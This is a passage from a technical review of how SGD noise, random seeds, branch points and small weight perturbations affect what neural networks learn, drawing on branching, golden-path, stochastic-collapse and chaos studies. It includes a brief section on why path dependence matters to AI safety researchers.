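Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained models that read text one byte at a time, in six sizes from 0.8 million to 170 million parameters (weights). Each model trained on 200 bytes of educational web text per parameter. For each size, they saved checkpoints after 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes per parameter and continued each one on the same remaining text in a different order. They then measured the spread between the original run and each continuation, and divided it by the spread between two runs that had nothing in common, neither initialization nor data order. This gives the share of the spread that survives when two runs share their beginning. The rest is lost, and over the range they measured it follows a simple law:

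share of spread lost = 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Here b is the branch point and T is the full training budget, so b/T is the fraction of training that the two runs share. For runs that share 10% of training, 0.857 × 0.1^0.445 ≈ 0.31, so they lose about 31% of the spread.

| Training shared (b/T) | Spread lost, by the law | Spread lost, as measured | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 5–10% | measured |
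| 1% | 11% | | interpolated |
| 2.5% | 17% | 12–17% | measured |
| 10% | 31% | | interpolated |
| 12.5% | 34% | 30–34% | measured |
| 50% | 63% | | interpolated |
| 62.5% | 70% | 62–75% | measured |
| 90% | 82% | | extrapolated |

The measured ranges cover the five larger models on held-out text from the training collection, while the law comes from a fit to results on web pages crawled in August 2026. A fit to the held-out text results gives almost the same law, 0.846 × (b/T)^0.467. Both fits leave out the smallest model because its earliest branch had 4% more spread than the independent pair, so its loss of spread was negative and had no logarithm.

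This curve has no apparent point of no return. Each time the shared part of training doubles, the lost share rises by a factor of about 1.36, whether early or late in training. Two copies that separate halfway through the run can still develop more than a third of the difference between unrelated models.

The copies' final weights are also more alike when the copies separate later. When they separate after 0.5% of training, the correlation between their final weights is between 0.37 and 0.58, depending on model size. When they separate after 62.5%, it is at least 0.94. Even with such similar weights, these copies keep between 25% and 38% of the spread.

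### How far to trust the law

The experiment has one original run and one independent comparison run per model size. The four continuations for each size share both, so an unusual comparison run would shift all four results in the same direction. The 20 values used in the fit are therefore far from independent, and their agreement is a poor guide to how much the curve would change with new seeds.

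The law also fails at the end of training. If b equals T, the two runs are identical and all the spread is gone, but the formula gives a reduction of only 86%. Its figure of 82% for runs that share 90% of training is also doubtful. The learning rate is constant for the first 80% of the run and then decreases, which weakens the noise, and all the measured branch points come before that decrease.

As in the branching experiments on barriers, late copies also have less time to grow apart, so part of the lost spread may come from the shorter time rather than a more settled network. Checks at shorter training budgets suggest that the loss depends separately on the branch point and the total length of the run, not only on their ratio. The law therefore describes how much difference later noise makes within a fixed budget, without isolating how receptive a given checkpoint is to that noise. For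 ResNet-20, the shorter time can't be the whole explanation, because Fort and colleagues saw disagreement fall with later branching even when they trained the copies until disagreement had levelled off.

The effect is also small. Pooling two independent copies of the largest model lowers its loss by about 0.017 bits per byte. The law describes shares of this quantity and does not measure how much it matters in use.

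Within these limits, the law fits the ResNet-14 result better than it might seem to. Under the law, sharing 10% of training reduces the spread by 31%. For small differences, spread grows with the square of the gap between two networks' predictions, while the number of changed top answers grows roughly in proportion to the gap. A 31% fall in spread therefore means about 17% less disagreement. The standard deviation of accuracy, which is proportional to the square root of disagreement, would fall by only 9%, or 0.02 points, which is the size of the measurement error. So "almost no change after 50 epochs" and "a third of the spread already lost" can describe the same behaviour. This is only a rough check, because it combines several approximations and applies a law for language models to an image classifier.

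### Copies that share a basin and still disagree

These results could still fit the view that the outcome is settled early, because networks in the same basin can make different predictions. Neither Summers and Dinneen nor Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured barriers, so their networks may have been in the same basin for most of the run.

Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested this answer most directly in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, because they measured the basin and the benefit of pooling in the same networks. They trained a ResNet-20 up to a checkpoint, continued it five times with different data orders, and pooled the five results. To confirm that the copies shared a basin, they mixed the weights of all five in random proportions. The mixtures were about as accurate as the copies, whereas mixtures of five independently trained networks lost between 54 and 72 points of accuracy. The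 researchers then compared how much accuracy each group gained by pooling.

| Data | Training shared | Gain from pooling, one basin | Gain from pooling, independent runs | Share of gain lost | Spread lost at that point, by the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 1.0 points | 1.4 points | 28% | 29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21% | 2.4 points | 4.7 points | 49% | 43% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 23% | 4.0 points | 7.5 points | 46% | 45% |

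The copies in one basin kept between half and nearly three quarters of the gain from independent runs, so their answers must differ a good deal. The last column is calculated from the law for language models. It agrees with the results more closely than one would expect, since the law is about loss and the table is about accuracy. The agreement does not hold for vision transformers, a different kind of image classifier, whose copies lost between 37% and 51% of the gain, while the law predicts about 30%.

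Lion and colleagues also varied the branch point on CIFAR-100. Later branching made the copies better connected but their predictions less diverse, and this trade-off was gradual.

They then tried to find more varied networks in the same basin by training each copy partly to imitate a network from a different basin. On CIFAR-100 this raised the accuracy of the pooled ensemble from 75.9% to 77.6%, close to the 78.2% of independent runs. They conclude that a single basin contains much of the variety found across basins. Their figures support only the weaker conclusion that a basin contains networks that together do almost as well as independent ones. Imitation also raised the average accuracy of the individual copies, from 73.5% to 75.3%, and the gain from pooling them did not grow. The ensemble improved because its members were more accurate, with no sign that they were more varied. Ordinary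 training noise may also not reach these networks.

Frankle and colleagues found that in pruned networks, which have had most of their weights deleted, copies that ended in the same basin also gave more similar answers. Copies of a pruned ResNet-20 trained from initialization disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test images, half the maximum possible given their error rates. Copies trained from a stable checkpoint disagreed on about 350, or 21% of the maximum. Full-sized networks showed no such link, so a shared basin does not guarantee shared answers.

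### What the answer concedes

The measurements are consistent with each other because networks in the same basin can make different predictions. The spread in accuracy can't show which basin a network is in, so no result on spread counts against the claim that the basin is settled early. If Summers and Dinneen's remark about the beginning of training is also meant to cover basins, it claims more than the spread can support.

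As the gradual view holds, the answers a network gives are not settled when its basin is. An early checkpoint is enough to put two copies in the same basin, so that their weights can be averaged. It is much less useful for predicting which photographs a network will misclassify, because later noise will change many of them. The claim that early training determines the outcome therefore holds for the average error and the region of weight space, but not for individual answers.

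The gradual view also needs qualifying, because by its own law the steps at the start of training have the most influence. Sharing the first 0.5% of a run removes 8% of the spread, while extending the shared part by the same amount halfway through removes about 0.3%. The middle of training still has a large total effect because it contains many more steps. Sharing the first tenth of the run removes 31% of the spread, and continuing to share from there to 62.5%, the last measured branch point, removes another 39%.

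## The view that noise changes the path of training but not what is learned

The first two views differ over how long the noise sample, the particular data order a run gets, keeps changing the network. A third view concerns the noise level in a different kind of training. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) studied single-pass training, in which the network sees each example once, as is usual for large language models. They propose that SGD then noisily follows a "golden path", the route gradient descent would take if it computed every gradient exactly. On this hypothesis, a noisier run moves along the path more slowly and less steadily but learns much the same function.

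In the competing "fork in the road" view, high noise leads training into one region and low noise leads it into another, so the finished networks differ in kind. Most earlier work on noise favoured this view. Researchers had found that small batches and high learning rates lead to flatter valleys of the loss, where networks tend to do better on new data. They credited SGD with an implicit bias, a tendency to favour some of the many solutions that fit the training data. Vyas and colleagues accept this explanation for training that reuses its data, but dispute it when training makes only one pass through the data.

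### Small and large batches on fresh data

They trained three networks at several batch sizes, once on fresh data and once on a small data set that the network saw repeatedly.

| Network | Fresh data | Reused data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | CIFAR-5m, about 5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of those images |
| ConvNeXt-T, an image classifier | ImageNet for 10 epochs, with augmentation | a tenth of ImageNet |
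| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights | C4, a collection of web text | about 100 million tokens (pieces of text) |

The ImageNet run only imitates a single pass, since the network sees ten altered versions of each photograph.

On fresh data, larger-batch runs had lower test loss at any given step. On reused data, the loss curves at first followed those for fresh data and then flattened. The large-batch runs flattened at a higher loss, so small batches did better in the end, as the earlier work had found.

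The comparison is per step, and a step with a batch of 512 uses eight times as much data as a step with a batch of 64. For the same number of examples, the order on CIFAR-5m reverses and larger batches do worse. Vyas and colleagues interpret this as small batches needing less computation, not as small batches reaching a better solution.

A network that never sees an example twice cannot overfit, but a push towards certain solutions can still lower its test loss. Vyas and colleagues tested this with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. A little weight decay lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m even in a single pass. SGD noise could also have helped on fresh data by providing such a push.

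### Changing the noise level in the middle of a run

Larger batches might do better because they lead training down a better path that noisy runs can't reach. To test this, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with a batch of 64 for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then raised the batch to 512 with the learning rate unchanged. The loss dropped sharply, then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 throughout, shifted to the right, so the noisy run was behind but on the same path. Switching at other steps gave the same result. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, the curves matched without a shift.

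When they made the opposite change, cutting the batch from 512 to 64 after 960 steps, the loss jumped and then followed a shifted copy of the high-noise curve.

The sudden drop is weak evidence by itself. Part of a noisy run's loss comes from its weights jittering, and a larger batch removes the jitter wherever the network is in weight space. The later part of the curve is stronger evidence, since a network on a worse fork should not keep improving like one on the better fork. Even so, two networks with equal losses can give different answers.

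Vyas and colleagues also compared predictions, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one model gives two possible continuations probabilities of 80% and 20% and another gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.2. They measured the distance between a network whose noise they had lowered partway through training and a network with low noise throughout, at points where both had the same loss. For comparison, they also measured the distance between two low-noise networks with different seeds. The two distances were almost identical on both C4 and CIFAR-5m. On CIFAR-5m, they lowered the noise by raising the batch size from 32 to 512 after 1,500 of 12,000 steps. Networks that kept the high noise level stayed further from the low-noise ones. Starting all the CIFAR-5m runs from one initialization gave the same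 result.

Two low-noise runs also differ from each other, so the experiment shows only that an early stretch of high noise adds no visible difference beyond the usual one between seeds. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' language models, which also made a single pass through the data, that usual difference shrank slowly as two runs shared more of their training. The golden path is therefore a claim about the noise level only, and a different data order still gives a network with somewhat different predictions.

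### Why the hypothesis holds for a quadratic loss

For one simple kind of loss, Vyas and colleagues prove the hypothesis. Take a single weight w with loss ½hw², where h is the curvature, and let each gradient carry a random error ξ with mean zero and variance σ². One step of SGD is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η[h·w(t) + ξ(t)] = (1 − ηh)·w(t) − η·ξ(t)

Averaged over many runs, the error term disappears:

mean(t+1) = (1 − ηh)·mean(t)

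This is exactly the update of noiseless gradient descent, so the average position of the noisy runs lies on the noiseless path at every step. Noise only spreads the runs around that average:

variance(t+1) = (1 − ηh)²·variance(t) + η²σ²

expected loss = ½h·[mean² + variance]

More noise means more variance and so a higher expected loss at every step, as the experiments found. The formula also accounts for the snap. If ηh is 0.1, 81% of the old variance remains after each step, so 20 steps after a cut in the noise only about 1.5% of the excess variance is left. The proof in the paper covers any number of weights.

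The result depends on two properties of the example. The gradient is a linear function of the weight, so the average gradient over the scattered runs equals the gradient at their average weight. The loss also has a single valley, so noise cannot send runs to different minima. Neural networks have neither property, and Vyas and colleagues cite a toy problem in which high noise lets training escape a sharp valley where a run with less noise stays. The proof also assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere.

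Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, come closer to real networks. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row. It can only represent linear functions, yet its loss has no simple bowl shape and it learns in stages. The task is to imitate a fixed matrix, which one can break into separate directions, each with a strength s (a singular value). With two layers and no noise, the amount w learned along one direction grows as

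dw/dt = 2(s − w)·w

w grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, and stops when it reaches s. Starting from w = 0.01, a direction of strength 2 is half learned at time 1.3 and a direction of strength 1 at time 2.3, so the network learns strong directions first.

With SGD noise, the network still learned the directions in order of strength, but each took longer. The noise along a direction peaked shortly before the network had fully learned it, then fell to zero. The noisy runs end at the noiseless solution if the training labels contain no errors; otherwise, the weights keep fluctuating at the end. The derivation assumes fresh batches and a special balanced arrangement of the weights, but experiments without that balance gave qualitatively the same results.

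If the noise level changes only how fast training moves along its path, an engineer can change the batch size during a run without harm. Large training runs already do this; GPT-3's batch size, for example, grew during the initial phase of training. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, found that the variance of the noise grew as a language model's weights moved away from their initial values, and grew faster in larger models. They then increased the batch size with that distance while training models of up to a billion weights on C4. For the same amount of text, this gave a lower validation loss than either a small or a large fixed batch, and it took under a tenth of the steps of the small-batch run. This is what we would expect from the golden path hypothesis, although they compared losses and not the functions the models learned.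 Other researchers use the hypothesis to simplify their work. The experiments in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) use a single pass over the data, partly because earlier work had found that SGD noise has a negligible effect in that setting.

### Reused data

Vyas and colleagues say the simple form of their hypothesis fails in weight space, since networks can compute similar functions with their neurons in a different order or with some neurons inactive. The hypothesis therefore doesn't conflict with the branching experiments, in which copies of one checkpoint end in separate basins. They say it also fails when training reuses data.

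When training makes a single pass through the data, each batch is a new sample from the data distribution, so its gradient equals the gradient of the expected loss on unseen data plus an error that averages to zero. When data repeat, the batch gradients average to the gradient on one fixed training set, and a network that follows this gradient long enough fits the peculiarities of that set. Noise can then change which solution the network reaches.

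Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023), in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, measured how much noise it takes to affect training. They trained networks to sort MNIST digits into even and odd and CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and everything else, stopping when the network classified every training image correctly by a set margin. They express the noise level as a temperature, T = η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. Below a threshold temperature, noise had no effect on how far the weights moved. Above it, more noise made the weights move further and training take longer. The threshold fell as the training set grew, roughly as the inverse square root of its size in most of the networks they tested.

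This looks like the opposite of the golden path, in which plentiful data make noise harmless. The results probably differ because Sclocchi and colleagues trained until the network fitted every example, a point that a network seeing each example only once never reaches.

Whether noise helped accuracy depended on the network's regime. In the lazy regime, where the weights hardly change and the kernel stays nearly constant, noise raised the test error of a convolutional network trained on small training sets. With larger training sets, the error first rose and then fell as the temperature increased. In some other cases, the accuracy curve changed shape so much with training set size that the threshold was visible only in the movement of the weights.

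*On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent* (Sclocchi and Wyart, 2023) explains the threshold with a perceptron, a linear classifier. One input coordinate determines the correct label and the others are irrelevant. SGD noise pushes the weights at random in the irrelevant directions until their size settles at a value proportional to T. The perceptron classifies every example correctly only if the informative weight is large compared with the irrelevant ones. A larger training set contains examples closer to the boundary between the classes, so more noise and more data both require a larger informative weight, which takes longer to reach. If T is small compared with the margin, the irrelevant weights no longer matter and SGD behaves like plain gradient descent. If the batch is too large, the first few steps are so long that they set the size of the weights, and T no longer governs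 the outcome. Deep networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the same three regimes.

In the perceptron's noise-dominated regime, both kinds of weight grow in proportion to T, so noise scales up the classifier without changing its direction, and its accuracy stays about the same. In a deep network, by contrast, large weight changes take the network out of the lazy regime and let it learn new features of the data.

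On this account, the noise level has its effect late in training. The perceptron follows the single-pass dynamics until the number of examples it has not yet fitted falls to about the number of input coordinates. In one setting, with 8,192 examples and 128 coordinates, that is the last 1 or 2% of the examples. After that, the gradient on the training set departs from the true gradient, and training and test error separate. The reused-data curves of Vyas and colleagues similarly follow the fresh-data curves for most of training, then level off.

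### Stochastic collapse

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, describe another way noise can change the solution. Suppose two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights. Every batch gives them identical gradients, so they stay identical for the rest of training, and the network effectively has one neuron fewer. For most common activation functions, a neuron whose weights are all zero also stays at zero. Chen and colleagues call such arrangements invariant sets, because SGD can't leave one once it is inside.

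Inside an invariant set, noise can't separate the two neurons. Close to the set, the noise that could separate them is roughly proportional to the distance between them, and this kind of noise pulls a run inwards. Suppose a coin toss at each step multiplies the distance by 1.5 or by 0.5. The average over many runs stays at its starting value, as it would without noise, but one increase and one decrease together leave 75% of the distance, and ten of each leave only about 6%. A few runs move far away and keep the average up, while the typical run collapses towards the set, so almost no individual run follows the average path. The theorem for quadratic losses excludes this case by assuming that the noise is equally strong everywhere.

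Collapse occurs when the pull is stronger than the benefit of keeping the neurons apart to fit the data. Chen and colleagues show that with enough noise, a network can even settle at a point that noiseless gradient descent would move away from.

After training, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 had large groups of neurons with nearly identical weights in several layers. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. Batch size had no such simple effect, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) drives the collapse.

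Chen and colleagues' most useful experiment concerns a common practice among engineers. They trained at a learning rate of 0.1 until training loss and test accuracy stopped changing, after about 10,000 steps, then continued for varying lengths of time before cutting the rate to 0.01. The longer they waited, the fewer independent neurons remained and the higher the final accuracy was, even though the loss and accuracy had not changed during the wait.

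Chen and colleagues also analysed a two-layer linear network, in which noise stopped the network from ever learning directions weaker than a threshold set by the noise level. Corlouer and colleagues found no such effect, but they assumed that the noise along a direction fades once the network has learned it, whereas Chen and colleagues assumed that it continues at full strength.

The argument for collapse doesn't require the data to repeat, so collapse could in principle happen in a single pass. Vyas and colleagues compared predictions for two of their networks, ResNet-18 and GPT-2-small, and saw no lasting effect of this kind, but they didn't count independent neurons.

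### Why accuracy repeats although the answers do not

The golden path is one explanation for why different runs end up equally good. Keller Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* gives a more direct one, which covers ordinary training with reused data. Earlier work on CIFAR-10 had found seeds whose accuracies differed by 1.3 points, more than the usual gap between the two best published methods. Jordan asked whether the higher-scoring seeds produce better networks.

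He split the 10,000 test images into two halves and compared the accuracy of each of his 60,000 networks on both. If some seeds gave better networks, a network that did well on one half would also do well on the other. After 64 epochs of training, the two accuracies were almost unrelated. The best quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, and the single best network was no better than average there, so a seed's advantage was almost entirely specific to the images used to measure it.

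To estimate how much the networks really differ, Jordan subtracted the variance that independent mistakes on individual images would cause:

true variance ≈ observed variance − variance expected from independent mistakes

Independent mistakes account for almost all the variance of the 64-epoch runs, so the real differences between runs have a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. On ImageNet, he found 0.034 points.

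One pair of images illustrates the independence. About 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two results were unrelated, 21.97% of networks should have got both right, and 21.83% did. Here the training recipe fixes the probability that a run gets each image right, and the outcomes vary randomly from run to run according to those probabilities. Over 10,000 images, these random differences largely cancel, so the total number correct barely changes even though hundreds of individual answers do.

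Jordan could also predict the size of the remaining spread. It follows from a property called calibration, which other researchers had found in 2021. Consider a task with two classes, and all the images that a share q of runs label as cats. Calibration means that a share q of these images really are cats. Runs are wrong on the cats with probability 1 − q and on the rest with probability q, so the average error on the group is

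q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The variance of a single image's error is q(1 − q) in either case, which is half the error. Adding up n images gives

variance of accuracy ≈ error / 2n

For 5% error on 10,000 images, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Jordan grouped the CIFAR-10 classes into 511 different two-class tasks, and the formula predicted the spread closely in nearly all of them. It applies only when real differences between runs are small. Calibration alone does not guarantee this, so he had to measure it.

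The differences are not always small.

| Training | Spread of accuracy on the test set | Estimated real spread |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.15 points | 0.03 points |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 0.52 points |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

BERT is a language model, fine-tuned here to recognize whether two sentences mean the same thing. Running several seeds and keeping the best gives a better model for BERT-large, but for the fully trained ResNet-9 it would only select the seed that happens to do best on the test set.

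Differences between networks can also grow when the test images are unlike the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and tested them on sketches of the same objects. The estimated real spread in accuracy was 0.257 points, more than seven times the spread on ordinary photographs, and he could not say why.

Later studies have found more exceptions. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input cannot change the answer, which is a stricter property than accuracy. Across ten seeds, this measure had a standard deviation of 28.8%, and the best and worst seeds were 83% apart. Seeds that did well on one set of test data often did well on a second, with correlations of 96.3% and 45.5% on two data sets, compared with about 3% for accuracy in Jordan's experiment. Some seeds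 therefore seem to produce better networks by this measure, though how far the advantage carries over depends on the data.

Fine-tuned language models also vary between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe with different seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the variance due to the test set's limited size. Independent mistakes alone would give at most the test-set variance, and about half of it for a calibrated two-class task with a low error. Much of the variation must therefore come from real differences between the runs. In *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026), three seeds of a model that answers questions about musical performances reached 97.3%, 91.6% and 99.1% accuracy despite nearly the same final loss. Most of the gap came from comparison questions, on which one seed scored about 76% and another 100%.

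### The debate over path dependence

AI safety researchers have asked a more general version of the same question. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. They care about it because a safety check on a partly trained model is informative only if the model's early properties last. They list several possible meanings of path dependence, including variation between seeds, sensitivity to small changes in the training setup, and lasting effects of deliberate early interventions. They suspect that these go together but have no proof, and take no position on how path-dependent training is.

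A simple argument for low path dependence is that different laboratories get similar performance from networks trained with different seeds and slightly different code. One commenter on the post was ready to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current network designs. Another pointed out that language models of many sizes develop the same copying mechanism at about the same point in training. If later stages of training replace early structures with better ones, or if the data strongly favour one solution, the early details should have little effect on the final network.

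Other commenters doubted that there is one answer for all training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often give different results with different seeds. Low path dependence is also much harder to show than high path dependence, because it requires showing that two models behave alike on practically every input. Jordan's results support this: his ImageNet networks had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary photographs but differed more on sketches. Another commenter expected most of the path dependence that matters for safety to arise when a model's own behaviour influences its later training data, which happens in reinforcement learning but not in training on a fixed collection of text.

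A further objection is that random seeds may be the wrong test. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM* calls a training process path independent if it reaches roughly the same outcome "regardless of irrelevant details or randomness", but a process could be insensitive to randomness and still sensitive to details. Suppose all but one in 10^15 random initializations lead to the same result. No feasible number of seeds would reveal the exception, yet a deliberate change, such as 100 steps of training with a penalty on large weights, can produce a network that random initialization would almost never produce. Selecting a one-in-10^15 outcome takes about 50 bits, and the commenter who raised this point thought simple interventions could easily supply that much. If a thousand seeds give the same outcome, other outcomes are rarer than about 0.3% under random variation, but a deliberate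 change could still produce one.

The experiments on noise level are nudges of this kind because they change the training recipe, not just the seed. In single-pass training, Vyas and colleagues raised the batch size partway through and found that the earlier noise had no lasting effect on the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues trained on reused data and only lengthened the period at a high learning rate. Averaged over eight runs, the networks trained this way ended with fewer independent neurons and higher accuracy.

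## What makes the start of training so sensitive

Copies of a network that branch in the first few percent of training end in different basins, but the branching experiment can't show why. Each copy gets its own data order from the branch point to the last step, so the copies could separate because the noise disturbs them thousands of times, or because a network early in training amplifies any disturbance, however small. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by giving both copies the same noise.

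### One change, with everything else fixed

With the data order, the augmentation and the rounding all fixed, the weights at one step determine the weights at every later step. Kwok and colleagues trained a network to step t, copied it, and changed the weights of one copy once:

changed weights = W_t + s × ε

Here s is the size of the change and ε is its direction in weight space, scaled so that s = 0.01 means a change about 1% as large as the network's initial weights. Both copies then train to the end on the same batches in the same order, and the barrier between the finished copies shows whether the change mattered. Without the change, the two copies finished identical, so any barrier comes from that single change.

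Their main network is a ResNet-20 with about a million weights, roughly four times the usual number. It trains on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps with batches of 128, or 64 epochs. The learning rate rises to 0.1 during warm-up, the first 2% of the run, and then falls linearly. They measure the barrier in training loss relative to a straight line between the two endpoint losses, and average it over three runs.

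At initialization, changing the weights by 0.01% was enough to produce a large barrier, and so was changing a single weight by that amount. Summers and Dinneen had already found that changing one bit can change a network's answers. The barrier shows that a tiny change also sends the network to another basin.

The sensitivity fades quickly. When Kwok and colleagues made the same changes 0.5% of the way through training (step 125, about a third of the first epoch), the barriers were much smaller. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10% of the initialization scale produced any barrier.

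The early drop must come from the state of the network. Both copies train with the same noise, and a copy changed at step 125 still has 99.5% of its training ahead, so the noise and the time left to grow apart are almost the same as for a change at step 0. The comparison at 50% is harder to interpret because the copies have only half the run left and train at a lower learning rate.

Noise still matters because it determines how large the disturbance is. Fresh noise after a branch point disturbs the weights at every step instead of once. A network can be stable to a small disturbance and unstable to a larger one at the same point in training. Frankle and colleagues found that ResNet-20 withstands ordinary SGD noise from 3% of training onward, and Kwok and colleagues found that resistance to larger changes keeps growing after that.

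### The direction of the change

They tried two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation follows the gradient on a fresh batch of examples, which amounts to one extra training step rescaled to size s. A Gaussian perturbation draws a random number for each weight from the distribution used at initialization.

At initialization, Gaussian and batch changes both gave high barriers, so the direction of the change hardly mattered. Later in training, the network tolerated larger Gaussian changes than batch changes. A likely reason is that the loss is steep in only a few directions, and a gradient points mostly along them. With a million dimensions, a random change typically has only about 0.1% of its length along any given direction, so most of it goes where the loss is nearly flat. Results from branching experiments, which use gradient noise, may therefore not apply to other disturbances, such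 as rounding error.

Changing only the biases and normalization weights, which are a small part of the network, gave similar trends. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity is a property of the whole training process, not of one type of layer.

They also compared how the trained copies represent 1,000 images, using angular CKA, a measure that is 0 when two networks represent the images in the same way and π/2 when their representations have nothing in common. Earlier and larger changes gave bigger angles, and bigger angles came with higher barriers. Averaging the outputs of two copies also improved accuracy more when the copies differed more. So copies in different basins differ in what they compute, and neuron order, which a later section covers, does not seem to be the whole difference.

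### How a small gap grows

Why would the state of the network make such a difference? Suppose two copies differ by a small gap along one direction in weight space, and the loss has curvature h in that direction. One step of gradient descent changes the gap to

new gap = (1 − ηh) × old gap

The gap shrinks if h is positive but below 2/η. It grows if h is negative, as on a hilltop, or above 2/η, where the valley is so steep that each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last.

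Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, use a one-weight loss with two valleys:

L(w) = w⁴/4 − w²/2

A one-dimensional loss with valleys at w = −1 and w = 1 and a hilltop at w = 0 shows how sensitivity depends on position. The curvature is −1 at the hilltop and 2 at the bottom of each valley. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the gap between two nearby runs by about 1.1 near the hilltop and 0.8 near a valley floor. Two runs that start at 0.0000001 and −0.0000001 are in different valleys after about 170 steps. If they start the same distance apart on either side of w = 1 instead, the gap shrinks to about 1% of its original size in 20 steps. A new network may be in a similar position to the runs near the hilltop, though its loss has a million dimensions, too many to plot.

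If a gap keeps growing by the same average factor, it grows exponentially:

gap after n steps ≈ initial gap × e^(λn)

The number λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. When the gap grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and an initial change ten times smaller gives a gap ten times smaller at any given step. Both patterns end when the gap becomes too large for the formula to hold.

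Kwok and colleagues found that in ResNet-20, neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. The curves for different sizes of change were also almost indistinguishable. The researchers say this contradicts the simple picture from dynamical systems theory, and they leave the actual mechanism open.

Jiménez-González and colleagues did find exponential growth in a much simpler network. It had one hidden layer of 64 neurons and was trained on MNIST, using the full training set at each step, so there was no SGD noise. At a learning rate of 10, copies whose initial weights differed by at most 10⁻⁸ separated exponentially for about 30 steps, after which the distance levelled off. Averaged over 50 initializations, the growth rate λ was about 0.68 per step, which multiplies a gap by about 700 million in 30 steps.

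These results may be compatible, because Kwok and colleagues rule out only exponential growth sustained through training. A burst of thirty steps would take up about 0.1% of a 25,000-step run and would barely be visible on a plot of the whole run. After the burst, the gap would no longer depend on the size of the original change, as the nearly identical curves show. This is only a conjecture, because the learning rate in the MNIST experiment was 100 times higher than the one for ResNet-20, and the small network showed no exponential growth at low learning rates.

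Sensitivity may sometimes help training. The small network needed the fewest steps to reach 90% accuracy at a learning rate of about 7.5, close to the rate at which nearly every initialization showed exponential growth. Jiménez-González and colleagues think this instability helps training search more widely before it settles.

### Settings that change the sensitivity

Kwok and colleagues varied the training recipe one setting at a time. They then repeated the experiment, with all runs reaching 88 to 90% test accuracy.

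| Change to the standard recipe | Effect on stability |
|---|---|
| Warm-up over 20% of training instead of 2% | higher |
| Batch of 512 instead of 128 | higher, but the appendix reports the opposite |
| An 8-layer, wider network with a similar number of weights | higher, the most of any single change |
| Adam instead of SGD | lower |
| Weight decay | lower, but the appendix reports slightly higher |

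The paper's main text and the conference poster by Kwok and colleagues disagree with its appendix about batch size and weight decay. According to the appendix, larger batches raised the barriers, and weight decay made training slightly more stable, especially just after initialization. Hepburn and colleagues found that larger batches shrank the barrier, which supports the main text on batch size. The effect of weight decay is best treated as unknown.

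The effect of warm-up is easier to explain. If the learning rate rises linearly, it is 0.025 at step 125 with the short warm-up and 0.0025 with the long one. The long warm-up therefore makes updates much smaller during the most sensitive steps. By the formula for the gap, a smaller learning rate also makes a gap grow more slowly on a hilltop. Kwok and colleagues speculate that the wide network trains closer to the constant-kernel regime, in which there can be no barrier. They suggest that Adam and weight decay lead to sharper regions of the loss.

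The noise level also matters in these experiments, even though both copies get the same noise sample. A larger batch weakens the shared noise, which changes the path both copies follow and the curvature along it.

Combining the wide network with the long warm-up gave more stability than either alone, but a change at initialization still left a barrier. Kwok and colleagues found instability near initialization in all the networks they trained from scratch and describe it as universal, but Frankle and colleagues found that the small LeNet on MNIST was stable to full SGD noise from its first step. The instability seems to disappear when the task is easy enough. In fine-tuning, where training starts from an already trained network, changes generally do less harm, but more pre-training does not always help (see the section on language models).

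### When two studies rank the networks in opposite orders

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, with a change of size 10⁻⁷ and identical noise for both copies. They varied when they made the change and when they later compared the copies. They compared the direction of the weights, the barrier in test loss and the disagreement on test images. For VGG-16, a large barrier appeared only if they made the change by about iteration 2,500 and compared the copies after that iteration. For ResNet-20, the corresponding cutoff was between iterations 100 and 500. They call this early sensitivity the chaos effect.

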